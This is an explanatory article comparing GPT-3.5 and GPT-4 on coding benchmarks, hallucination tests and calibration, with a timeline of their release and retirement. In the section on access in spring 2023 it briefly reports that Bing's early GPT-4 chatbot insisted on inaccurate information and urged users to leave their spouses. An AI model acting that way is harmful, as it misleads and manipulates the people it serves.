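# How much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5 at coding and everyday tasks, and why users disagreed about it

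## What were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and who could use them?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were large language models built by the American company OpenAI. Large language models are programs that write text or computer code in reply to what a person types. GPT-3.5 was the family of models behind the first ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI opened to the public in November 2022. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, and within ChatGPT only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, at $20 a month, could use it. Everyone else stayed on GPT-3.5 for the next fourteen months. Throughout that time, some people who had tried both models found GPT-4 far better, while others could barely tell the two apart.

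Users on both sides of the disagreement could cite OpenAI's launch announcement. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. But it acknowledged that the difference between the models "can be subtle" in casual conversation.

### How OpenAI made them

Both models went through two stages of training. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict each next token in an enormous body of text. Tokens are the units of text a language model reads and writes. Each is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and the average is about three quarters of an English word. After each prediction, the training software compares it with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable. Over a vast number of repetitions, the model picks up grammar, facts,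 programming languages and some ability to reason, because all of these help it predict the text. OpenAI took the text from the internet and from data it had licensed. It said the collection included both right and wrong solutions to maths problems, and statements that contradicted each other.

After pre-training, a model only continues text. If it is given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions as if it were continuing an exam paper. The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns it into something like an assistant. People rate possible answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they rated highly. OpenAI used the same process for GPT-4 as for GPT-3.5, but added a reward for refusing harmful requests. It spent six months on this kind of adjustment before launching GPT-4.

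Most of the raw ability seems to come from the first stage. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did about equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. The second stage mainly affects whether the model answers a question, what tone it uses, and how closely it follows instructions. Two models with the same second stage might well sound alike in small talk even if one could solve much harder problems, which may be part of why the difference was easy to miss.

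Neither stage gives the model a way to look anything up. It produces likely text, which can be false. A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as a court case that never took place. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both hallucinated, and both were weak on recent events. GPT-4's training data mostly ended in September 2021.

OpenAI did not say how much larger GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites competition and safety as reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, amount of computing, training data and training method. OpenAI did explain how the two models were related. It had rebuilt its training software and designed a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, and GPT-3.5 was the first "test run" of the new system, a year before GPT-4's release. The engineers found and fixed some bugs before training GPT-4.

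OpenAI also accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss, which is the model's error in predicting the next token, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. It fitted the formula L(C) = aC^b + c to the smaller models' results, where C is the amount of computing, a and b describe how the error falls as computing grows, and c is the error that no amount of computing removes. Loss does not convert into a number of working programs or useful emails, so the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in actual use had to be measured separately.

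Training text that comes largely from the internet may include questions, or even answers, from the tests that researchers later use to grade a model. This is called contamination, and it inflates scores. OpenAI found that a minority of the exam problems were in GPT-4's training data, so it also ran each exam without those problems and reported the lower of the two scores. It discarded its results on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, after discovering that the training data accidentally included portions of it. It had also deliberately trained GPT-4 on part of the practice set of GSM-8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. OpenAI still judged the exam results representative, but outsiders could not inspect the training data and had to rely largely on OpenAI's word.

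Many requests have no single right answer, so the usual test is a blind comparison, in which a judge sees two answers without knowing which model wrote which. OpenAI ran one on 5,214 prompts that users had sent to its systems. It showed human labellers one answer from each model, in shuffled order, and asked which the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of the prompts. OpenAI had first filtered out very short and very common prompts, giving "Hello, ChatGPT!" as an example, so the figure leaves out some of the lightest use.

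### What people could use in spring 2023

When GPT-4 launched, OpenAI wrote in its ChatGPT release notes that there were "no updates to free accounts". Plus subscribers got GPT-4 with a message cap that OpenAI adjusted according to demand, and they kept GPT-3.5 for everything else.

Until August 2023, ChatGPT switched back to GPT-3.5, the free model, whenever a Plus subscriber opened a new chat. Subscribers who forgot to pick GPT-4 from a menu did not get the model they were paying for.

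OpenAI also added features to the Plus subscription. It rolled out web browsing and plug-ins (connections to other companies' services) in May 2023, followed in July by a tool that let ChatGPT run code and analyse uploaded files. GPT-4 could accept images from the start, but most subscribers could not send it images until late September. By that autumn, anyone comparing the paid and free products was comparing these features as well as the two models.

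People could use GPT-4 for free through the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. In mid-March, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on "an early version" of GPT-4 for the past five weeks, Fortune (2023) reported. Some people had therefore used GPT-4 before its official release without knowing it. Fortune also mentioned the chatbot's tendency to insist on inaccurate information and to urge users to leave their spouses. Microsoft removed the waiting list in early May, but users still needed its Edge browser and a Microsoft account, according to TechRepublic's *Bing AI Chat is now open to everyone, though still in preview* (2023).

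Developers had separate access through the API (application programming interface), which let their own software send text to a model, and they paid by the token. GPT-3.5 was already available through the API, but GPT-4 had a waiting list until July 2023, when OpenAI opened it to all paying API customers, as announced in *GPT-4 API general availability*.

### How much text each model could handle

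A model's context length is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. The user's instructions, the conversation so far, any pasted document and the answer itself all have to fit within it. When a chat outgrows the limit, the software has to drop or condense the earlier parts, and the model then replies without the details that were removed. Someone asking for a recipe is unlikely to reach the limit, but a programmer who pasted in several long files or a student who pasted in a whole dissertation would notice it quickly.

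GPT-4 launched with a context length of 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. A less widely available API version accepted 32,768 tokens, which OpenAI estimated at about 50 pages. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI sold to developers, initially accepted about 4,000 tokens, and OpenAI later added a 16,000-token option, according to its November 2023 price comparison.

These figures were for the API, and ChatGPT users did not necessarily get the full amount. In May 2024, a contributor to the OpenAI developer forum thread *What model is ChatGPT Plus using?* listed limits of 8,000 tokens for free accounts and 32,000 for Plus. The newest GPT-4 model in the API accepted 128,000 at the time.

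### Several models under one name

OpenAI kept revising both models after release. In the names of the early dated versions, the last four digits give the month and day. For example, gpt-4-0314 is the GPT-4 of 14 March 2023, and gpt-4-0613 is its successor from that June. GPT-3.5 Turbo went through at least four dated versions. Developers could request a dated version and keep getting the same model, or request plain "gpt-4" and get whichever version OpenAI currently recommended. Two researchers who used the same plain name in April and September 2023 could therefore have tested different models. ChatGPT users could not stay on a fixed version, which is relevant to the complaints, common from 2023 on, that GPT-4 had got worse.

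Two later models caused more confusion, since both carried "GPT-4" in their names.

OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, on 6 November 2023. Its knowledge covered events up to April 2023, and its context length was 128,000 tokens, enough for more than 300 pages. It was also cheaper to run through the API. GPT-4 Turbo replaced the earlier model in ChatGPT, although the menu still offered "GPT-4". *Generative AI as Development Platform*, an article on the website of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, said that month that GPT-4 Turbo "now underpins ChatGPT". A user in the forum thread *Sunsetting GPT‑4 in ChatGPT (not in API)* later wrote, "Real GPT-4 was gone November 2023." The 2024 thread on ChatGPT Plus contains the same interpretation of the label, though forum users do not speak for OpenAI.

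GPT-4o followed on 13 May 2024. The "o" stands for "omni", because OpenAI designed the model to handle text, images and sound together. OpenAI advertised it as having "GPT-4-level intelligence" at much greater speed, and gave free users access too, with a lower message limit than subscribers had. After that, the free and paid versions of ChatGPT were no longer divided between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

A test from the summer of 2023 probably used one of the first two GPT-4 versions, while a test from 2024 may have used GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. It is harder to tell which version a person remembers as "GPT-4". Someone who first subscribed to ChatGPT in January 2024 almost certainly used GPT-4 Turbo there rather than the original. Someone who tried Bing in February 2023 used an unfinished version.

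### From release to retirement

The ChatGPT dates below come mainly from the release notes, and the API dates from *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of models it is withdrawing.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 to Plus subscribers; free accounts keep GPT-3.5 |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 Turbo |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o and gives free users limited access |
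| 18 July 2024 | OpenAI introduces GPT-4o mini, a small model that it rates above GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 30 April 2025 | "GPT-4" leaves ChatGPT; GPT-4o replaces it |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT in its turn |
| 26 March 2026 | OpenAI shuts down the original version, gpt-4-0314, in the API |
| 23 October 2026 | OpenAI shuts down gpt-4-0613, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo in the API |

At launch, OpenAI promised to support the original version, gpt-4-0314, only until June 2023, but it remained available for almost three years after that. If the forum users are right, the model subscribers lost in April 2025 was actually GPT-4 Turbo, labeled as GPT-4. OpenAI let business customers keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until April 2026, a few weeks longer than everyone else.

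The last shutdown went ahead as planned. Four days later, Batista (2026) reported in *Fim de uma era*, for the Brazilian technology site BIT magazine, that gpt-4-0613 and GPT-4 Turbo were no longer available. By November, OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns no longer included GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. Some versions of GPT-4o remain in the API until 14 January 2027. When OpenAI emailed developers about the closures in April 2026, one protested in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* that many had spent a great deal of time tuning these older models to their needs.

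Once OpenAI shuts down a model, it no longer accepts requests through the standard API. The company says some developers may be able to keep a retired model running by buying dedicated capacity, but nearly everyone else who wants to compare GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 must now rely on tests run while both were available. OpenAI's current models are far more capable than either. GPT-6 Astra, which entered OpenAI's *Changelog* on 3 September 2026, can operate a computer and complete complex tasks from start to finish. Even the smaller GPT-6 models accept prompts of 272,000 tokens, about 33 times GPT-4's original limit.

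## How much better was GPT-4 at writing code?

GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5 at short programming problems. On the test researchers used most, it solved between 20% and 39% more problems, depending on who ran the test and how strictly. On a harder set of interview-style puzzles, it solved nearly three times as many. Both models failed almost every time at repairing faults in real software, where GPT-4 made only a handful more repairs than GPT-3.5 in every 300 attempts.

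Programming is a convenient place to start measuring because a computer can grade the code. Judges may disagree about whether an email is well written, but anyone can run a function and see that it returns 13 when it should return 12.

### How a coding test works

The test researchers used most was HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The model receives the first line of a function, which gives its name and inputs, and a short description of what the function should do, then writes the rest. A grading program runs the finished function on hidden inputs, and the model fails the problem if any output is wrong. Nobody reads the code, so its style doesn't affect the score, but the function must finish within a time limit.

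In problem 58 of HumanEval, the function receives two lists and must return the elements they have in common, sorted and without repeats. Given [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], it should return [2, 3]. ChatGPT, running GPT-3.5, wrote a function that found the shared elements and sorted them. Its last line then turned the sorted list into a set, which in Python drops repeats but does not preserve order. On HumanEval's own inputs the numbers happened to come out in order, so the function passed. It failed when Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) tried it on two copies of the list [6, 8, 1] in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*

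Testers usually report pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves on a single attempt. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers can remove this randomness by making the model pick the most probable token at every step, which gives one fixed answer per problem. If 110 of the 164 answers pass, pass@1 is 67%.

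### OpenAI's results

That was roughly GPT-4's score at launch. OpenAI reported 67.0% on HumanEval for GPT-4 and 48.1% for GPT-3.5, or about 110 problems against 79.

OpenAI expected the improvement on HumanEval and registered forecasts before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing, using the formula −E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k), where C is the amount of computing, E is the average over the problems in a group, and α and k are positive constants. As C grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. The forecasts were close for most groups, with the main exception being the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. Much of the gain on small self-contained functions therefore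 seems to be what more computing would ordinarily produce.

OpenAI also used problems from LeetCode, a website where many programmers practise for job interviews. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. GPT-3.5 solved 12, 8 and none.

OpenAI also reported ratings for both models on Codeforces, a website that runs programming competitions and gives each contestant an Elo rating. GPT-4 was rated 392 and GPT-3.5 was rated 260, both below the 5th percentile of human contestants. The gap between two Elo ratings predicts how often the higher-rated side wins, and by the usual formula, GPT-4's 132-point lead means it should beat GPT-3.5 about 68% of the time.

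That reading relies too heavily on the ratings, however. OpenAI ran each model on ten recent contests of about six problems, with ten attempts per problem, and simulated each contest 100 times. In roughly half of the simulations, the model solved nothing and so got a rating of zero. In its best contest, GPT-4 reached about 1,300 and GPT-3.5 about 1,000. The published ratings average those occasional successes with many zeros. They show that both models were poor at competitive programming, but they are weak evidence of how much worse GPT-3.5 was.

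### Three ways to state the same gap

GPT-4 solved 67.0% of the problems and GPT-3.5 solved 48.1%, a difference of 19 percentage points. This means GPT-4 solved 39% more problems, while the failure rate fell 36%, from 51.9% to 33.0%. The same results support an enthusiast's claim that GPT-4 eliminated more than a third of the failures and a sceptic's claim that it made no difference to about four problems in five.

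The sceptic's figure depends on the small assumption that GPT-4 solved every problem GPT-3.5 did. In that case, out of 100 HumanEval-style requests, both models would have produced working code for 48, neither would have for 33, and only GPT-4 would have for the other 19. A programmer who sent five such requests to both models might have seen one difference, or none.

The LeetCode results, worked out in the same three ways, pull apart much further.

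| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Difference in points | More problems solved | Fewer failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 67.0% | 48.1% | 19 | 39% | 36% |
| LeetCode easy | 31 of 41 (76%) | 12 of 41 (29%) | 46 | 158% | 66% |
| LeetCode medium | 21 of 80 (26%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 16 | 163% | 18% |
| LeetCode hard | 3 of 45 (7%) | 0 of 45 (0%) | 7 | no ratio possible | 7% |

GPT-4 solved about 2.6 times as many problems as GPT-3.5 at both the easy and medium levels, but the improvement would have mattered more to users on easy problems. GPT-3.5 usually failed on those and GPT-4 usually succeeded, which is enough to change whether a person bothers to ask. On medium problems, the failure rate fell from nine in ten to about three in four, so a user would still have had to check everything and rewrite most of it.

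The difference in percentage points is probably the most useful of the three for someone deciding whether to pay, since multiplying it by the number of requests gives the number of extra working answers. The comparison of failures matters more to someone who loses an hour to each broken function. The ratio is the easiest to misread, because it can be very large even when both models almost always fail.

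### Stricter grading

If a wrong function could pass, as on Problem 58, the scores were too high, and lenient grading may have raised GPT-4's score by a different amount than GPT-3.5's.

Liu and colleagues built a tool called EvalPlus to find out. HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem, most of them simple. EvalPlus gives ChatGPT a correct solution and prompts it to write inputs that might expose a faulty one, which yields about 30 per problem. Software then makes small changes to these inputs depending on their type, such as adding 1 to a number, removing an item from a list or repeating part of a piece of text. It discards any input that breaks the rules of the problem. The researchers had written out these rules by hand for 83 of the 164 problems. Finally, it runs the model's function and a correct solution on the same inputs and compares the results. A function also fails if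 it takes much longer than the correct solution. The average number of tests per problem rose to 764.1.

The extra tests mostly catch code that works in the ordinary case but fails in others. The hardest problems for the 26 models in the study included ones with several conditions to satisfy at once, ones with awkward inputs (such as negative numbers in a check for primes) and ones that needed an efficient method.

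People make these mistakes too. Liu and colleagues found errors in 18 of HumanEval's reference solutions. One rejected 31 December 1999 as an invalid date because it was missing a pair of brackets. None of the original tests included a date that would have revealed the error.

Under the stricter grading, GPT-4's score dropped from 88.4% to 76.2% (from 145 problems to 125), and the score of ChatGPT, meaning GPT-3.5, dropped from 73.2% to 63.4% (from 120 to 104). GPT-4 still wrote more functions that worked, but for both models, about one in seven of the functions that had passed the original grading was wrong.

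The extra tests barely changed GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 when measured by problems solved, but shrank it considerably when measured by failures. GPT-4 solved 21% more problems than GPT-3.5 under the old tests and 20% more under the new ones. It had 57% fewer failures under the old tests but only 35% fewer under the new ones, because its failures rose from 19 to 39 while GPT-3.5's rose from 44 to 60.

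GPT-4 scored highest on both the original tests and the new ones. Two freely available coding models, WizardCoder-CodeLlama and Phind-CodeLlama, did no better than GPT-3.5 on the original tests but beat it on the new ones, with 64.6% and 67.1%. So by late 2023, programmers who wanted something better than free ChatGPT for small functions had alternatives to GPT-4, though the better one still scored nine points lower than GPT-4.

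#### Why GPT-4 scored 67% in one study and 88% in another

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, while Liu and colleagues found that it scored 88.4% on the same original tests. That 21-point difference is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

The most likely explanation is that the studies tested slightly different things. OpenAI gave the base model, GPT-4 before RLHF, the opening of each function to continue. Liu and colleagues used the finished chat models through the API, wrapped each problem in an instruction to write the code, and extracted the program from the reply. A model trained to follow instructions should do better when it gets one. This is an inference from the two set-ups. Neither study tested the cause, and differences between model versions may also have contributed.

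GPT-3.5's score rose even more in the second study, by 25 points to 73.2%, so GPT-4's lead narrowed from 19 points to 15. The second study is the better guide to what ChatGPT users got, because they were also giving instructions to finished chat models. With ten attempts at each problem in that study, GPT-3.5 solved 88.6% at least once, about the same as GPT-4's score on a single attempt.

### Were the problems in the training data?

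HumanEval had been public since 2021, and LeetCode and Codeforces problems are widely available online, often with solutions, so there was a real risk that the training data included test problems.

To check whether the test problems were in GPT-4's training data, OpenAI stripped the spaces and symbols from each problem, picked three stretches of 50 characters at random and searched the data for them. It found matches for 25% of HumanEval. When it left those problems out, GPT-4's score fell slightly, from 67.0% to 65.58%. It found no matches for the LeetCode and Codeforces problems.

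This is only partly reassuring because, as OpenAI acknowledged, the method can miss a problem whose wording differs slightly from the copy in the training data. It also searched only for the questions, so it would have missed a page that discussed the solution without reproducing the question.

Another check is to compare GPT-4's performance on problems from before and after its training cutoff of September 2021. It could hardly have memorised the newer problems, so if its ability is genuine, it should do about as well on them as on older ones of the same difficulty. The programmer Horace He tried this on Codeforces in March 2023 and found that GPT-4 solved easy problems from before the cutoff but not comparable newer ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discussed this evidence that month in their essay *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*. OpenAI's own Codeforces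 result is consistent with it, since GPT-4 did very poorly on recent contests.

The Codeforces comparison by date is good evidence that GPT-4's results on old, public problems overstated what it could do with new ones, but weaker evidence that they overstated its lead over GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 was also trained on internet text, so contamination would widen GPT-4's lead only if GPT-4 had memorized more of that text. It may well have, since it was the more capable model, but the comparison did not measure this.

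A German university exam offers a cleaner comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because its questions were new. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam*, entered ChatGPT for the second-year algorithms and data structures exam at the University of Tübingen on 16 February 2023. They had written the exam before they thought of the experiment. They copied ChatGPT's answers by hand onto an exam paper and slipped it into a pile of about 200 others. Ten teaching assistants, one for each exercise, marked the pile without knowing that it included ChatGPT's answers.

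GPT-3.5 scored 20.5 out of 40, just above the pass mark of 20. When GPT-4 came out a month later, the researchers repeated the exercise, and GPT-4 scored 24, almost the same as the students' average of 23.9.

The result is imprecise because the total difference was only 3.5 points and GPT-4's answers, though marked under the same scheme, were not marked blind. In the blind round, one assistant had overlooked a mistake worth half a point, so small marking errors were clearly possible. GPT-4 scored higher on six exercises, the same on two and lower on two, including the dynamic programming exercise, for which GPT-3.5 had written very good pseudo-code (an informal outline of a program).

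GPT-4's score was 17% higher, close to the 20% difference on the strict version of HumanEval and far below the LeetCode ratios. The exam also gave marks for partly correct answers, which narrows the gap between scores, and it included proofs, diagrams and multiple-choice questions as well as code. The questions were new, but the models may have been trained on similar ones, since Bordt and von Luxburg noted that solved exercises much like theirs are easy to find online.

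### Repairing real software

Working programmers often have to find out why something in a large existing program is going wrong and change it without breaking anything else. They rarely write an isolated function from a two-line description.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) turned that job into a test. It collected 2,294 issues (bug reports and requests for new features) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and paired each one with the change a human programmer had eventually made. The average project contained 438,000 lines of code, and the average human fix changed 33 of them.

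No model of 2023 could take in 438,000 lines of code, so a keyword search first picked out files that looked relevant. The model received those files along with the issue and wrote a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The grading software applied the patch and ran the project's own tests, all of which had to pass. At least one test had failed before the human fix and passed after it, and typically another 51 or so checked that everything else still worked. The model had one try and could not run the code or open another file.

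In a revised edition of the study, GPT-3.5 resolved 0.17% of the issues, GPT-4 resolved 1.31%, and Anthropic's Claude 2 resolved 1.97%. On a smaller selection of 300 issues that were easier to understand on their own, GPT-3.5 resolved one and GPT-4 resolved eight.

It is not entirely clear which version of GPT-4 the researchers used. They name a June 2023 version with the longer context length of 32,768 tokens when describing their set-up, but call the model "GPT-4-turbo" in the results table.

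GPT-4 made eight times as many repairs, but some of that advantage had little to do with programming skill. GPT-3.5 could take in only half as much text as GPT-4. Even when the researchers chose the right files, these fitted into its context length for only 58% of the issues, against 84% for GPT-4. The keyword search handicapped both models. At one common setting, it missed every file that needed changing in almost half of the cases. Both models also struggled with the patch format, and only about 26% of GPT-3.5's patches and 27% of GPT-4's could be applied to the code without an error.

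The researchers also gave the models a much easier version, in which they didn't have to search for the relevant code and had little text to read. It showed only the lines that the human programmer had changed and 15 more on either side. GPT-4 resolved 3.40% of the problems and GPT-3.5 resolved 1.09%, so GPT-4's advantage fell from eight times to about three. That is still a substantial difference in ability, but both models failed so often that they would be about equally unhelpful to someone waiting for a repair.

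These results give another hint of contamination. Most models did about equally well on issues from before and after the start of 2023, but GPT-4 solved 1.96% of the older issues and none of the newer ones. However, the researchers ran GPT-4 on only a quarter of the issues in that comparison to save money, and it solved so few overall that the zero could easily be due to chance.

SWE-bench measured what the models could do alone in a single attempt. A programmer using ChatGPT could paste in the right file, run the generated code and report any errors, but SWE-bench did not measure how much this help would have improved GPT-4's results.

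### How long a task could each model finish?

Both models could solve HumanEval problems, but SWE-bench was too hard for them. Comparing them on a single scale requires tasks that range from trivial to very long.

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, built such a scale from human working time. As Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, define it, a model's 50% time horizon is the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Experienced professionals first do the tasks against the clock. The model then attempts the same tasks by itself, with tools, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

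log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β).

A time horizon of four minutes means that the model can manage tasks that take a skilled person four minutes. The person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day, because the tasks require no background knowledge. The figure does not measure how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

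In January, after enlarging its collection from 170 tasks to 228, METR (2026) published its latest estimate for the original GPT-4, which fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.9). METR did not re-estimate GPT-3.5, which would have needed considerable changes to the software through which models use tools. Its only figure for GPT-3.5 is therefore the old one, which *AI Doubling Rate*, a course page that reproduces METR's first set of results, lists as 36.3 seconds.

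GPT-4's horizon was therefore about nine times as long as GPT-3.5's on the old tasks, or six times as long if we compare GPT-4's newest figure with GPT-3.5's old one. METR found that the best models' horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. At that pace a six- to ninefold increase takes 18 to 22 months, but METR's release dates for the two models are only a year apart, so GPT-4 was a bigger step than usual by this measure. However, METR dates its GPT-3.5 to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT opened, so free users in 2023 may have had a slightly better version.

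The estimates are also rough in other ways. METR said in January 2026 that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, though somewhat smaller for comparisons between models. Horizons as short as GPT-3.5's also depend on a set of very short tasks, which METR considers lower-quality than some other easy benchmarks. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which matters little here because it had inflated the results of recent models more than those of early ones.

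In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, challenged METR's assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI as they get longer for people. They reanalysed METR's data without that assumption and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes are all of similar difficulty for AI models. Below and above that range, longer tasks are harder, as METR assumed. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

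GPT-4's horizon falls inside this flat stretch, so it hardly matters whether the true value is 3.5 minutes or 5.4. GPT-3.5's horizon, at 36 seconds, falls below it. To get from 36 seconds to 2 minutes, a model has to handle tasks that really are harder, and that alone is more than a threefold increase. The objection therefore doesn't eliminate the gap between the two models, though "six times" or "nine times" overstates it.

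The time horizons also suggest that the difference would have shown on programming requests that take a person from about a minute to perhaps half an hour, where GPT-4 had a fair chance of success and GPT-3.5 was more likely to fail. Either model could probably handle a ten-second job, such as recalling the right command, and neither could handle a job of several hours. Similarly, the gap on LeetCode was wide on the easy problems and narrow on the hard ones, where both models mostly failed.

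Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5 hours and 20 minutes on METR's enlarged collection of tasks. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a limit that later models have exceeded.

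## Did GPT-4 make things up less often?

GPT-4 made things up less often than GPT-3.5 in most tests, but the size of the improvement varied widely. In one study it invented references about two-thirds less often, while in another it made only a fifth fewer factual errors. Hallucinations are harder to count than faulty code, because someone has to check the facts and decide how wrong an answer must be to qualify.

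OpenAI published the first comparison when it launched GPT-4. It tested both models on nine sets of questions designed to provoke false answers, and compared their replies with ideal ones from people. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5, with clear gains on every topic. OpenAI's launch announcement described this gain as "40% higher", a relative increase that could be mistaken for 40 percentage points.

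The two figures agree if GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, since 66.5 is both 19 points above 47.5 and 40% higher. So GPT-4 still failed about a third of the questions, and GPT-3.5 failed a little over half. OpenAI chose hard questions on purpose, so neither figure measures how often the models were wrong in ordinary use.

OpenAI kept the test private, so outsiders cannot check the ideal answers or how strictly the judges applied them. The choice of questions may also have favoured GPT-4. To test for false statements about the world, OpenAI started with real material flagged as untrue, reviewed it and wrote correct versions where it could. If that material came from earlier ChatGPT models, which seems likely, the test included many questions that models related to GPT-3.5 had already got wrong. OpenAI also used ChatGPT data to train GPT-4 to hallucinate less, so the training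 may have resembled the test.

GPT-4's lead was larger, at 29 points, on closed-domain hallucinations. These are details a model adds when it is supposed to work only from a given text, such as a claim in a summary that isn't in the article. But GPT-4 did some of the judging, alongside people. OpenAI had also used GPT-4 in training to list the hallucinations in an answer, rewrite it and check it again, repeating this up to five times, and then used the before-and-after pairs in RLHF. Some of the 29 points may therefore reflect GPT-4's judgments in the test matching those used to train it.

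### Popular falsehoods

OpenAI also used a public test, TruthfulQA, which pairs questions with false answers that a model is likely to choose, often because people repeat them a lot. One question asks whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. GPT-4 correctly chose "yes" instead of the proverb. Another asks for the surname of an American rock singer named Elvis whose father was an actor. The answer is Perkins, but GPT-4 chose Presley.

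GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test before RLHF, but much better afterwards. OpenAI said its work on hallucinations raised the score from about 30% to about 60%, though the 30% was for an unspecified "earlier version" that may not be GPT-3.5.

This is the reverse of the exam results, where RLHF made almost no difference to GPT-4. Training a model to predict text does little to favor facts over popular falsehoods, since the falsehoods may appear more often in the text. In RLHF, people rate the model's answers and can mark falsehoods down. But GPT-3.5 had also gone through RLHF, so human ratings cannot explain the whole gap. GPT-4 may have had more knowledge for the training to bring out, or the extra work on hallucinations may have helped.

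GPT-4's improvement on TruthfulQA may also have come from training on the test questions. The improvement appeared after RLHF, and OpenAI did not check whether its RLHF data contained those questions.

### Confidence and calibration

A false answer does less harm if the model signals that it is unsure. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

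OpenAI checked GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It compared the probability the model gave each answer option (A to D) with how often that option was right. The two matched closely before RLHF but much less closely afterwards.

Pre-training encourages calibration because it trains the model to reduce a penalty that overconfidence increases. Suppose a model answers many two-option questions and gets 70% of them right. The penalty for each question is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct option. If it always puts 90% on its choice, the average penalty is −0.7 ln(0.9) − 0.3 ln(0.1), or about 0.76. If it puts 70% instead, the average falls to about 0.61, the lowest possible without the model learning more.

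RLHF instead rewards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI did not explain why calibration suffered, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such losses to this change of objective. OpenAI published the comparison only for GPT-4, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-3.5 was any better at judging its own answers. ChatGPT users did not see these probabilities and had to go by the wording of the answers, and OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong".

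### Wrong answers and invented references

Researchers outside OpenAI soon ran their own comparisons, using fewer questions but publishing their methods. *Why Does ChatGPT Fall Short in Providing Truthful Answers?* (Zheng, Huang and Chang, 2023) tested the March 2023 versions of both models on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark based on Wikipedia. One question was whether the New Orleans Outfall Canals are the same length as the Augusta Canal. They are, but GPT-3.5 gave one length as 22 miles and the other as 7.

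GPT-3.5 got 70 of the 200 questions wrong and GPT-4 got 51 wrong. Two people sorted these errors by cause. Factual errors, in which the model didn't know a fact or had it wrong, fell only from 46 to 37, which the researchers called a marginal improvement. Other errors, such as misreading the question or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct facts, fell from 24 to 14. GPT-4 seems to have improved more at understanding questions and reasoning about them than at knowing the facts, although the drop of nine factual errors could easily be chance.

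Zheng and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 directly for the facts it had been missing. In 6 of the 46 cases, it could supply the fact and then answer the original question. In the other 40, it had not memorised the fact.

Giving GPT-3.5 the relevant facts helped far more than switching to GPT-4. GPT-3.5 got 14 of the 200 questions wrong with accurate evidence in the prompt, while GPT-4 got 51 wrong without it. So a free user who pasted in the right source could expect better answers than a subscriber who used GPT-4 without one. But finding the right source is hard. In a further test of 500 questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 58% to 73% when the prompt included just the relevant sentences, but only to 60.3% when it included the whole Wikipedia section that contained them.

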